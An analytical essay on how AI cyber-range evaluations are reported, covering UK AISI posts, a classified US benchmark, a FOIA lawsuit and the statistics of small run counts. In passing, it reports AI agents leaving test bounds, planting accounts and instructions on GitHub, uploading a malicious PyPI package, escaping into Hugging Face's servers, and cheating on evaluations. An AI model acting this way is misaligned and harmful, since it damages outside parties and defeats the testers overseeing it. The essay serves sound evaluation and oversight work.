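Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but most of those came from one sustained line of activity. It went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even these fractions are shaky estimates of how often the models misbehave, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

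AISI says open internet access and disabled classifiers were standard in its cyber testing, so Mythos Preview probably attacked The Last Ones under those conditions in April. Readers of the April post had no way of knowing whether the model could search for help online.

The faulty prompts matter at least as much to anyone who relies on AISI's scores. An agent that believes a task has no permitted solution may give up early or try something strange, and neither shows how well it can hack. AISI has since added checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, and it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Readers would not have learned of this fault from a routine post that gave only completions and average steps.

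OpenAI published its own account on 4 August, with details that AISI's post leaves out. OpenAI (2026) explains that the agents had to compromise three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify what they could do on the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol also set up a server with attack code for a known vulnerability in software on the range. The developer thus made a little of the network description public. A tester that wants to keep a layer secret has to agree on this with everyone who holds a copy.

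AISI also released a 35-page technical annex that discusses five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The software developer Simon Willison describes one of the annex's diagrams on his blog, in *Incident Report* (2026). The diagram includes a timeline covering 34.5 hours and replaces the names of people and accounts with labels such as "PERSON_C". It quotes the agent's public messages but only summarises its reasoning.

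Replacing the names protects the people the agent approached, and readers lose almost nothing. They lose more when the agent's reasoning is summarised. AISI leaves open whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and outsiders would need its exact words to form a view. Anthropic released a transcript from another incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that they were real, and anyone can check that interpretation against the transcript.

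### What the disclosure cost

Disclosing the incident certainly embarrassed AISI. Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" and was surprised that it had let the agents onto the internet without network restrictions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) treated the disclosure as one of a growing number. Openness also didn't guarantee that people would believe the tester's motives. Out-Law reports that some commentators had wondered whether the developers' own disclosures, a few days earlier, were publicity stunts.

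AISI also had a lot of work to do. It notified GitHub and other affected parties, helped to remove what the agents had left behind, disabled access to the tested models for all users, and began arranging an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But AISI would have owed most of this work to the people affected by the incident even if it had published nothing.

The most serious risk of publishing is reduced access to models. OpenAI announced that it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. AISI depends on such permissions, so a stricter policy could weaken its tests. But OpenAI learned of the incident from AISI the day before publication and could have made the same decision after a private warning.

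I expect attackers to gain little from the post, which is mostly about fake identities, malicious code contributions and hidden instructions for coding assistants. Defenders already know these techniques, and AISI gives no working path through either range.

An incident that affects outsiders creates pressure to publish that an ordinary test does not. GitHub users had seen the malicious code, and one had opened it in an isolated environment, so the incident might have become public anyway. The disclosure still shows that AISI can publish safeguard settings, run counts and prompt errors while keeping its networks secret, so the range's secrecy is a poor reason to leave those details out of routine reports.

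### How developers' reports compare

Developers' reports on their own models have gaps too. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the chemical and biological tests in reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues. For most tests, two analysts graded independently, then all three authors settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

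Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but the account of any single test generally met far fewer. None of the reports included an example question, full details of how the testers got the model's best performance, or the evidence that would overturn its conclusions. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so the average report was probably worse.

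One of their cases shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden the improvement. A range score could mislead in the same way if the tester counted milestones in one report and steps in the next.

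AISI could keep a dated change log like the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note identifying which alignment tests it had constructed after training and a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. AISI could have used a similar log to explain to readers of the April post why its count for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones doubled in May.

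Outside firms also publish results for the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* names the company's three test suites, explains what each measures and breaks down the scores by difficulty. On easy tasks against real products, success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra. Irregular has also published a scoring method for multi-stage attacks in *Introducing SOLVE+*. A range tester can likewise publish its scoring rule separately from the scenarios.

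### A minimum public record

STREAM is a useful starting point because McCaslin and colleagues designed it for tests with dangerous content. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partially or not at all. Only information in the report itself counts, so a link to an earlier paper earns no credit. A tester can omit a sensitive detail without penalty if it shows the detail to an independent party and prints that party's statement.

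The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts material from biological tests into three tiers. The public gets high-level findings and limitations, trusted networks get in-depth methods, and private datasets stay private. This division is too cautious for cyber ranges if testers treat every setting as an in-depth method. A token budget, for example, belongs in the public tier.

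A minimum record for a restricted range would have ten items. Most follow STREAM, but the items on the network, the transcripts and secrecy are additions.

1. **Conclusion:** what the result shows about the model, and the situations to which it does not extend.
2. **Model:** the exact version, the safeguards in force, and any difference from the public release.
3. **Runs:** the outcome of every run on every range, including runs that crashed or that the tester discarded.
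4. **Conditions:** the token budget, the kinds of tools, internet access and a paraphrase of the instructions, including what was off limits.
5. **Scoring:** the event that counts as success, and how the tester decides that an agent has completed a step.
6. **Human baseline:** the time a professional would need, and whether it comes from timed trials or an expert's estimate.
7. **Network:** the rough number of machines, the starting access, the defences, the builder and the version of the range.
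8. **Sample:** one typical step, with sensitive details removed.
9. **Transcript check:** how many transcripts people or software reviewed, and what faults or cheating they found.
10. **Secrecy:** which layers the tester is withholding, why, until when, and who outside has seen them.

The next table applies the record to AISI's April post on Mythos Preview. AISI does not explain its omissions in the post, so the replies in the table are guesses at what it would say.

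| Item | In the post? | AISI's likely reply to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Yes: the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once inside; AISI can't say for well-defended ones | No gap |
| Model | In part: name only | The developer has a say in what we publish about its model |
| Runs | In part: 10 runs, 3 completions, an average and a chart of the spread; no run count for Cooling Tower | General readers need a summary |
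| Conditions | In part: token budget | Our paper describes the set-up, and exact prompts could help attackers |
| Scoring | In part: 32 steps | The list of steps is most of the solution |
| Human baseline | In part: 20 hours for The Last Ones | We call it an estimate |
| Network | In part: corporate, without defenders | The paper has more, and a full description would spoil the range |
| Sample | No | Any step we publish could end up in training data |
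| Transcript check | No | Reviewing logs of this length takes too much time |
| Secrecy | No | Contracts may prevent it, and explaining a secret can give it away |

The post gets 4 out of 10 under STREAM's scoring, which gives each item one point, half a point or nothing. The total weights the items equally, although some matter more than others. AISI's statement of limits is clear and prominent, and a reader who remembered only that would not be badly misled.

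The reply about the paper is fair for the general design of the range. But the paper came out before the test of Mythos Preview, so it can't include the safeguards or internet settings AISI used for that model. A developer might reasonably object to publishing a version's internal name, but it has less obvious reason to object to "safeguards off", which AISI disclosed for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in August. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models, follows an evaluators' standard called AEF-1 and discloses which model configurations it had access to for each evaluation.

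AISI is right that it can't publish all 32 steps, but it could state whether software or a person decides that an agent has completed one. It could put the individual run results in a small file below the post, where general readers can skip them. It could also add a sentence on who estimated the human baseline. An estimate by the person who designed the route may be far too low, because that person already knows where everything is.

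The risk of contamination is a good reason not to publish a real step from a range still in use. AISI could instead write a new step of the same kind and difficulty and label it as an illustration. Reed and colleagues describe a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in Anthropic's report. Readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning, and one example would have shown them. An example step would likewise show what "lateral movement" involves in a range report.

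The objection about staff time is weak, because AISI has developed software for this work, including Inspect Scout, for analysing transcripts, and Transect, for following an agent's work through long logs. In a July post, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a range score is difficult to take at face value without a transcript check. The check need not cover every line, as long as AISI says how much it covered.

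STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, suggests that an independent party, such as a national AI institute, could vouch for what a developer leaves out. AISI is itself such an institute, so when it is the tester, someone else would have to vouch for the details that must stay secret. AISI's plan for METR to review the July incident is a precedent. A much smaller review could confirm that a step list exists and that the scores follow from it.

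The record can be short. Ostrey Power's laboratory, in the invented example, could publish something like this:

> A named model version, with safeguards off, opened a circuit breaker in 2 of 10 runs on a replica of a power company's network. In the other eight runs, it did not reach the substation. The model started each run on an office workstation with 50 million tokens, standard attack tools and no internet access, and it could attack any machine in the replica. A typical step is finding a reused password. Two engineers estimated that a professional would need 15 hours to do the same task. Software confirmed success by reading the breaker's position, and staff read all ten transcripts and found no cheating. The replica, version 1, was partly built by a contractor and has about 40 machines and antivirus software. It has no human defenders, so the result may not apply to a network with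 active defenders. We are withholding the layout, route and transcripts until 2031 at the latest to protect the network's owner and suppliers. No outsider has yet reviewed the withheld material.

The laboratory gave "owner and suppliers" as its reason because a more precise one, "an unpatched flaw in the substation controllers", would tell attackers where to look before the maker had released a patch. It can give the precise reason to an auditor now and to the public in June 2027.

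## Seeking the records of a classified test

AISI can choose to publish more about its ranges, but an outsider who wants the results of a classified test has to use a formal route. The United States has two main ones. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to existing records of federal agencies unless an exemption applies, and Congress can demand records that the public cannot get. A lawsuit over Executive Order 14409 shows how the FOIA route works, although the plaintiff wants the rules around the classified benchmark, not the benchmark itself.

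### What the order requires

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to do two things.

The first task was to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials. The wording does not make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model has crossed it. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, is only consulted.

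The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The section does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

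Developers may still hesitate to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic suspended the models within 90 minutes, and nobody had used that export-control authority on an AI model before. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

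Under one clause that could help outsiders, officials are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't define a researcher or specify who decides what is appropriate. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a researcher whom the NSA turned away could not sue under this clause. But the clause gives officials a basis for sending results outside the government. They could show a classified assessment to researchers with clearance, or write an unclassified version for everyone else.

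### Whether the benchmark uses cyber ranges

The order does not mention a cyber range, and neither do the public accounts of it by congressional researchers, reporters and the plaintiff in the lawsuit. A range would be a natural way to test advanced hacking ability, but the NSA could also use puzzles or ask models to find flaws in real software, so calling the benchmark a range test is a guess.

Reports about the NSA and Anthropic's Mythos model don't settle the matter. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, relaying New York Times reporting, describes the agency using Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. Those are real networks, and the article doesn't connect the work to the benchmark.

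### What officials have disclosed

Before the order, CAISI was the government's main tester of AI models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Some of those evaluations covered unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*). The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

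That month the Washington Post reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) concluded from the plans for the order that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies to lead, and the order's final text is consistent with that conclusion.

CAISI, later renamed CAISSI, has since stopped issuing public evaluation reports. The order did not require it to stop, but its agreements with developers may not have required it to publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Readers have therefore lost an official US source to compare with AISI's posts.

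The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was finished but would not describe its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The official explained why the unclassified document was being kept private by saying, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

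On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency was talking to developers about access to all their models. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, he did not confirm whether any developer had provided an unreleased model, or say whether the voluntary arrangement was fully running. He therefore left open whether the NSA had tested anything under the order.

The White House also told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Outside researchers can run these models with full control over the version and settings, so they would have been the easiest models for comparing a secret score with an independent test.

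Little is known about the cost. Reports of the NSA's spending cite unnamed sources, and the order gives no figure to check them against. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to develop a benchmark.

### Protect Democracy's requests and lawsuit

Protect Democracy is a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government. On 7 August it sent almost identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It did not send one to the NSA, although the NSA's director makes the main determination under the order.

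Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records. Three cover the framework's full text, the companies involved in it and its legal authority. The other three cover the terms, companies and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government set up under the same order to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

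An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a FOIA request. Protect Democracy asked for faster treatment, which the law allows when an organisation whose main activity is informing the public shows that the matter is urgent. Agencies have ten days to decide whether to grant such a request. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it lacked the staff and time to search. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not reply within ten days, and OSTP asked Protect Democracy to deliver its request another way.

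Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September. The order it drafted for the judge to sign (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required them to search for the records by 15 September and release all non-exempt ones by 30 September. The group argued for speed mainly on the grounds that developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release may go through the secret review. By the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, the rules might have governed several rounds of releases.

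The complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. This was sensible, because a court would be much less likely to order the release of classified test material than of an unclassified set of rules. But Protect Democracy could therefore win everything it asked for without the public learning any scores. None of the six categories directly covers a layer of a range result. The framework's text might still describe the model versions and safeguard settings that developers have to provide for testing, which would help anyone interpret a later result.

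OSTP quickly released a first set of records, 132 pages by mid-September, and Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows page after page of grey redaction boxes. The records revealed almost nothing except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the discussions.

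On 15 September the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes

### The letter and index of 30 October

ONCD answered the narrower request on 30 October in a letter on behalf of all four defendants. The defendants had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

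The letter came with a Vaughn index, named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision. In a Vaughn index, the agency describes each record it is withholding and gives the legal reason, so that the requester can challenge the decision and a judge can review it without either of them seeing the record. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the contents of the index.

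| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions | Description in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | The framework |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 | Includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel |
| 28 messages to AI companies, all emails except one letter | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | Name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model |

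Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. It is the only one of the four exemptions that always concerns national security.

Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, so its connection to national security depends on which statute the agency cites. ONCD cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. In other cases, Exemptions 1 and 3 overlap almost completely. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a ruling on records of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Office had cited a statute that protects intelligence sources and methods, and the court found that both exemptions depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence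 activities, sources or methods.

Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government. ONCD claims the privileges for communications with the president, deliberations before a decision, and legal advice. None of these privileges depends on national security. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. ONCD uses it to withhold the trusted partners' names because those names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence.

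The index shows that the government was clearing partners for early access by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was still doing so in mid-September, after Kosiba had declined to say whether companies were using the arrangement. The phrase "covered model" also suggests that at least one model has passed the secret threshold, unless ONCD used the term loosely.

The index lists no record described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Either the government never gave companies written terms, or the search missed them. A plaintiff can ask the court to examine whether a search was adequate.

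### How the exemptions might fare in court

As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed. In a FOIA case, the agency has to justify withholding records, and the judge can read them in private. But judges tend to defer to officials who plausibly explain how disclosure would harm national security.

ONCD's claim that Exemption 1 covers the framework is the most puzzling. In August a White House official treated the framework as unclassified, but in October ONCD withheld all seven pages partly because they were classified. The official may have been wrong or may have meant only that most of the document was unclassified, or someone may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 permits officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official. Protect Democracy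 can ask when officials classified the framework and who approved it. The August remark may not help much in court, since it came from an unnamed official in a news report.

ONCD also warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase does not match any of the three classification levels in Executive Order 13526, which uses "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret information, "serious damage" for secret and "damage" for confidential. It therefore does not clearly indicate how highly the government has classified the records.

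I doubt that all seven pages are exempt. FOIA requires an agency to release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The public executive order that created the programme already describes the 30-day access and the choice of partners, and says that the programme is voluntary. If the framework repeats any of this, ONCD has to explain why it can't release those sentences.

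The Exemption 3 claim also needs explaining, because the 2015 Act protects information that companies share about cyber threats, but the government wrote the framework. ONCD might answer that parts of the framework include information that companies submitted.

Exemption 5 looks strong for the draft executive order, since it was designed for documents such as drafts containing legal advice. It is weaker for the finished framework if, as Protect Democracy alleges, the government has shared the framework with selected companies, because a document sent to outside companies is harder to call internal. However, the presidential communications privilege can cover final documents. The Department of Homeland Security once used it to withhold an entire report required by an earlier executive order, according to a court document in Justia's *Council on American-Islamic Relations*. Several other agencies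 withheld only portions of the same report, so one agency's refusal does not prove that a document has to stay secret in full.

The names of the trusted partners may be the part of the records best protected from disclosure. A company could reasonably object to publishing its customer list, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know which organisations hold a powerful model before its release. But neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners, which Protect Democracy had also hoped to learn.

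### Requesting the benchmark's results

A request for the benchmark itself would have to go to the NSA, which would have stronger grounds for refusing. The agency could cite Exemption 1 for anything classified. It could also cite Exemption 3 with the National Security Agency Act of 1959, which allows it to withhold information about its functions and activities, classified or not. It may also refuse to confirm that a particular record exists. I expect a request for the scenarios, transcripts or solution paths to fail.

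A narrower request has a better chance of succeeding. FOIA covers existing records and does not oblige an agency to answer questions or write a summary. A requester can, however, ask for "records sufficient to show" a fact, which lets the agency satisfy the request with one page instead of searching thousands. Useful facts about the benchmark would be the number of models assessed, the number of runs for each and whether the developers had turned safeguards off.

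In the invented example of a test on Ostrey Power's network, someone who asks the government laboratory for "all records of the test" will wait a long time and then receive mostly redacted pages. The laboratory would withhold the network's layout under Exemption 1 if an official had classified it, the contractor's controller code under Exemption 4 and early drafts of the report under Exemption 5. The requester could instead ask for records sufficient to show the token budget, the safeguard settings and the outcome of each run, which none of those exemptions obviously covers.

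FOIA has no exemption for preventing the contamination of AI tests. If the laboratory invents a network and does not classify it, it may struggle to justify withholding the solution path, even though it has a good reason to. If a contractor wrote the solution, the laboratory could argue that it is confidential commercial information. Marking the file "controlled unclassified information" would not be enough, because that label is not itself an exemption. This helps explain why the Pentagon has asked Congress for broader power to withhold such records.

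A request for CAISI's evaluations is more likely to succeed than one for the NSA's. NIST is a civilian agency without the NSA's special statute, and some of the 40 evaluations covered models that are now public. A requester could ask for the final reports on those models and exclude the test questions. NIST might withhold details that a developer gave it in confidence, but it would have more trouble justifying withholding the scores.

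Anyone can also use a slower route under Executive Order 13526, which is to ask an agency to review a specific classified document for declassification and, if it refuses, appeal to an interagency panel. The requester has to describe the document well enough for staff to find it, which is difficult when its title is secret. A Vaughn index can help, since it may provide the title and date. The framework is not eligible for now because the procedure excludes information that is the subject of a pending lawsuit.

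### What Congress can obtain

FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress. Its committees can request classified records, question officials in closed hearings and issue subpoenas. Members have access to classified information by virtue of their office, though their staff need clearance. By law, intelligence agencies must also keep the intelligence committees informed of their activities. The NSA might argue that benchmarking a company's product is not an intelligence activity, but these committees authorise its programmes, which gives them leverage over it.

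A committee could therefore see every layer of a classified result, while a FOIA request is unlikely to reveal any. The committee could compare the threshold with the scores of the models just above and below it, and have a cleared expert on its staff read some of the transcripts. It could also ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to check whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently.

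Congress does not seem to have used these powers much. Protect Democracy wrote in September that Congress had not seen the rules. In July the Congressional Research Service could point out only what the order left undefined, including the term "covered frontier model." Some members have complained publicly. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that Representative Greg Casar accused the president of failing to keep the country safe from AI. But a single member can't issue a subpoena, and while one party controls both the White House and the committees, the chairs have little reason to confront the administration.

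This will probably change in January 2027, when Democrats will choose the committee chairs. According to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn’t Like Stephen Miller?*, they won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing to investigate the administration. It is uncertain whether they will make AI testing a high priority, and the executive branch can delay by negotiating over each document or claiming privilege. A court fight over a subpoena can take years.

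A committee that obtains classified information can't simply publish it, but it can ask the agency to declassify a summary. Members can also write to an agency about a secret programme and press for the letter's release. The ruling on the Director of National Intelligence's records concerned one such letter, which Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote in 2021. The Central Intelligence Agency had already released it with redactions.

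Congress could also require the NSA to publish an unclassified annual report giving the number of models it assessed, the number that passed the threshold and the conditions of the tests. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office has a similar duty, but it removed 25 years of reports, which shows that such a law needs a committee willing to enforce it.

### Which layers each argument reaches

The administration has argued for secrecy mostly piecemeal. TechRadar reports that the White House argues some aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret and national security tests could contain classified information. If the tests contain the NSA's own methods, that justifies keeping the network description, the solution path and the transcripts secret, and perhaps the threshold, but not the test conditions.

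Confidentiality is a second argument for secrecy, and the order's promise to protect developers' intellectual property supports it. A company that lends an unreleased model will not want rivals to learn its version name or weaknesses. This justifies secrecy about the model layer until the company releases the model. After that, the public has a stronger interest in knowing which version the government tested and whether the safeguards were on.

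The remark about not broadcasting unclassified material is not an argument for secrecy. The government has no general duty to publish such documents unprompted, but it needs an exemption to withhold one that somebody has requested.

Hickok is the only critic who addresses the benchmark directly. Her objection to a secret threshold also applies to the scoring rule, but not to the lower layers, since she accepts secrecy about what the government can detect. An unclassified description of the scoring method would meet part of her objection without revealing the threshold.

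Protect Democracy is more concerned about power and favouritism. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. This is a strong argument for releasing the legal authority, the terms and the criteria for trusted partners, but it does not require releasing any test material. The administration can reply that the scheme is voluntary, although the directive to Anthropic makes that reply less convincing.

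In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Protect Democracy objects in its complaint that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. The seven-page framework the group requested may not answer that question, because the details of the tests are probably part of the classified benchmark. The NSA could answer it with one unclassified sentence on the kinds of behaviour it tests for.

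The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks for more, arguing that the public should not have to accept important claims about AI entirely on faith in institutions. Applied fully, this principle covers all seven layers, since a score without transcripts still depends on trust in the tester. Publication can't satisfy the principle for a classified test, but inspection by cleared outsiders might.

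The score is the hardest layer to judge. The NSA could argue that naming the models that passed the threshold would tell foreign spies which ones to steal. But developers already advertise their models' cybersecurity abilities. Gold's report from May, before the order existed, quotes Anthropic's claim that Mythos was "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity.

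## Reading a score that cannot be rerun

If the NSA named the models that passed its classified benchmark, outsiders would have a result but no means of repeating the test. Readers of AISI's posts are already in that position. They can still judge a headline such as "the model completed the range" by working through six steps:

1. Find the tester's own count, with its date and the model version.
2. Work out which success rates fit that count.
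3. Check what the tester counts as completion.
4. Look for the conditions: other ranges tried, budget, safeguards, defenders, hints and starting position.
5. Find out who read the transcripts, and what they found.
6. Decide how far the report should change a belief, given how often such reports are wrong.

### Finding the tester's own count

AISI's count for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones was 3 of 10 in April 2026 and 6 of 10 in May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the count rose because the institute had received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model.

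The count for GPT-5.5 rose twice in three weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, gives AISI's result as 1 of 10. A week later AISI published 2 of 10, which is also the figure in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and in The Decoder's report. AISI reported 3 of 10 in the May post and did not explain the change.

The first rise more likely came from AISI running GPT-5.5 again or switching versions than from a new scoring rule. Between OpenAI's card and AISI's own post, GPT-5.5's average success rate on expert-level puzzles also rose, from 66.7% to 71.4%, while the older GPT-5.4 stayed at 52.4%. A new scoring rule would probably have changed both models' rates. OpenAI had given AISI two versions of GPT-5.5, one of which refused fewer hacking requests.

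The second rise is harder to explain. AISI may have made ten new runs each time, in which case the total is 6 of 30 and the changes are due to chance. It may instead have replaced runs that crashed, or reclassified a failed run as a success. AISI could clear this up in one sentence by saying which it did. Until then, the safest conclusion is that GPT-5.5 can complete the range but probably fails more often than it succeeds.

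Second-hand reports can add errors. Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reproduces a passage from the technology site Ars Technica that lists 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 2 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Somebody almost certainly swapped the two figures.

### What ten runs can settle

The table gives an exact 95% interval for each count, calculated by a standard method named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson.

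| Model | When published | Completed runs | Success rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The lower end for 3 of 10 is about 7%, the success rate at which a model would complete three or more runs in ten only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 65%, the rate at which it would complete three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Every rate in between is reasonably compatible with the count.

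These intervals are wide enough to matter in practice. If the true success rate were 30%, an attacker who could make five attempts unnoticed would get through at least once 83% of the time. That chance would be about 30% if the true rate were 7%, and over 99% if it were 65%.

One genuine completion in ten runs is enough to show that the model can complete the range, provided the agent kept to the rules and the range worked as described, because random commands would not get through 32 dependent steps. Ten runs are too few to determine how often the model succeeds, and they are a poor basis for ranking models.

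Fisher's exact test measures how easily luck could produce gaps like these. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally good, and luck alone decided how their nine successes were split between two sets of ten runs, the sets would differ by three or more successes 37% of the time. This share is the p-value (p = 0.37), and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established. For GPT-5.5's 2 of 10 against Mythos Preview's 3 of 10, the p-value is 1, the highest possible.

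A high p-value means only that these runs can't distinguish the two checkpoints, which may still differ in ability. Results on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, are some further evidence that the newer one was stronger. It completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first checkpoint never did. If the first also had ten attempts (AISI didn't give the number in its April post), a test that combines the two ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold.

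A tester needs between 40 and 50 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. Computing costs are no longer a good reason to stop at ten runs. Help Net Security gives medians of $168 and 15.4 hours for a run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, so fifty runs would cost about $8,400. Staff would also have to reset the network and read the transcripts, which would probably cost more than the computing.

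Mythos Preview's April average of 22 of 32 steps includes its three successful runs, so it overstates how far the failed runs got. If each success counts as 32 steps, the other seven runs averaged about 18, just over halfway. GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps, which is another reason not to read much into its 2 completions against Mythos Preview's 3.

Sample sizes can also change within a single chart. In the same April post, AISI averaged ten runs for Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens. For Claude Opus 4.5 and two other older models, it averaged fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, where the models look most capable.

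The intervals also assume that the runs are independent. The runs in AISI's July incident were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used. If later runs can use what earlier ones left behind, ten runs provide less information than ten independent runs would.

### When one success counts as a pass

OpenAI also tests its models on its own ranges, with a more generous rule. It runs each scenario 16 times and counts a single success as a pass. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, which OpenAI reports as a combined pass rate of 93.33%. This is the share of scenarios the model solved at least once, which a hurried reader could mistake for the share of its attacks that succeed.

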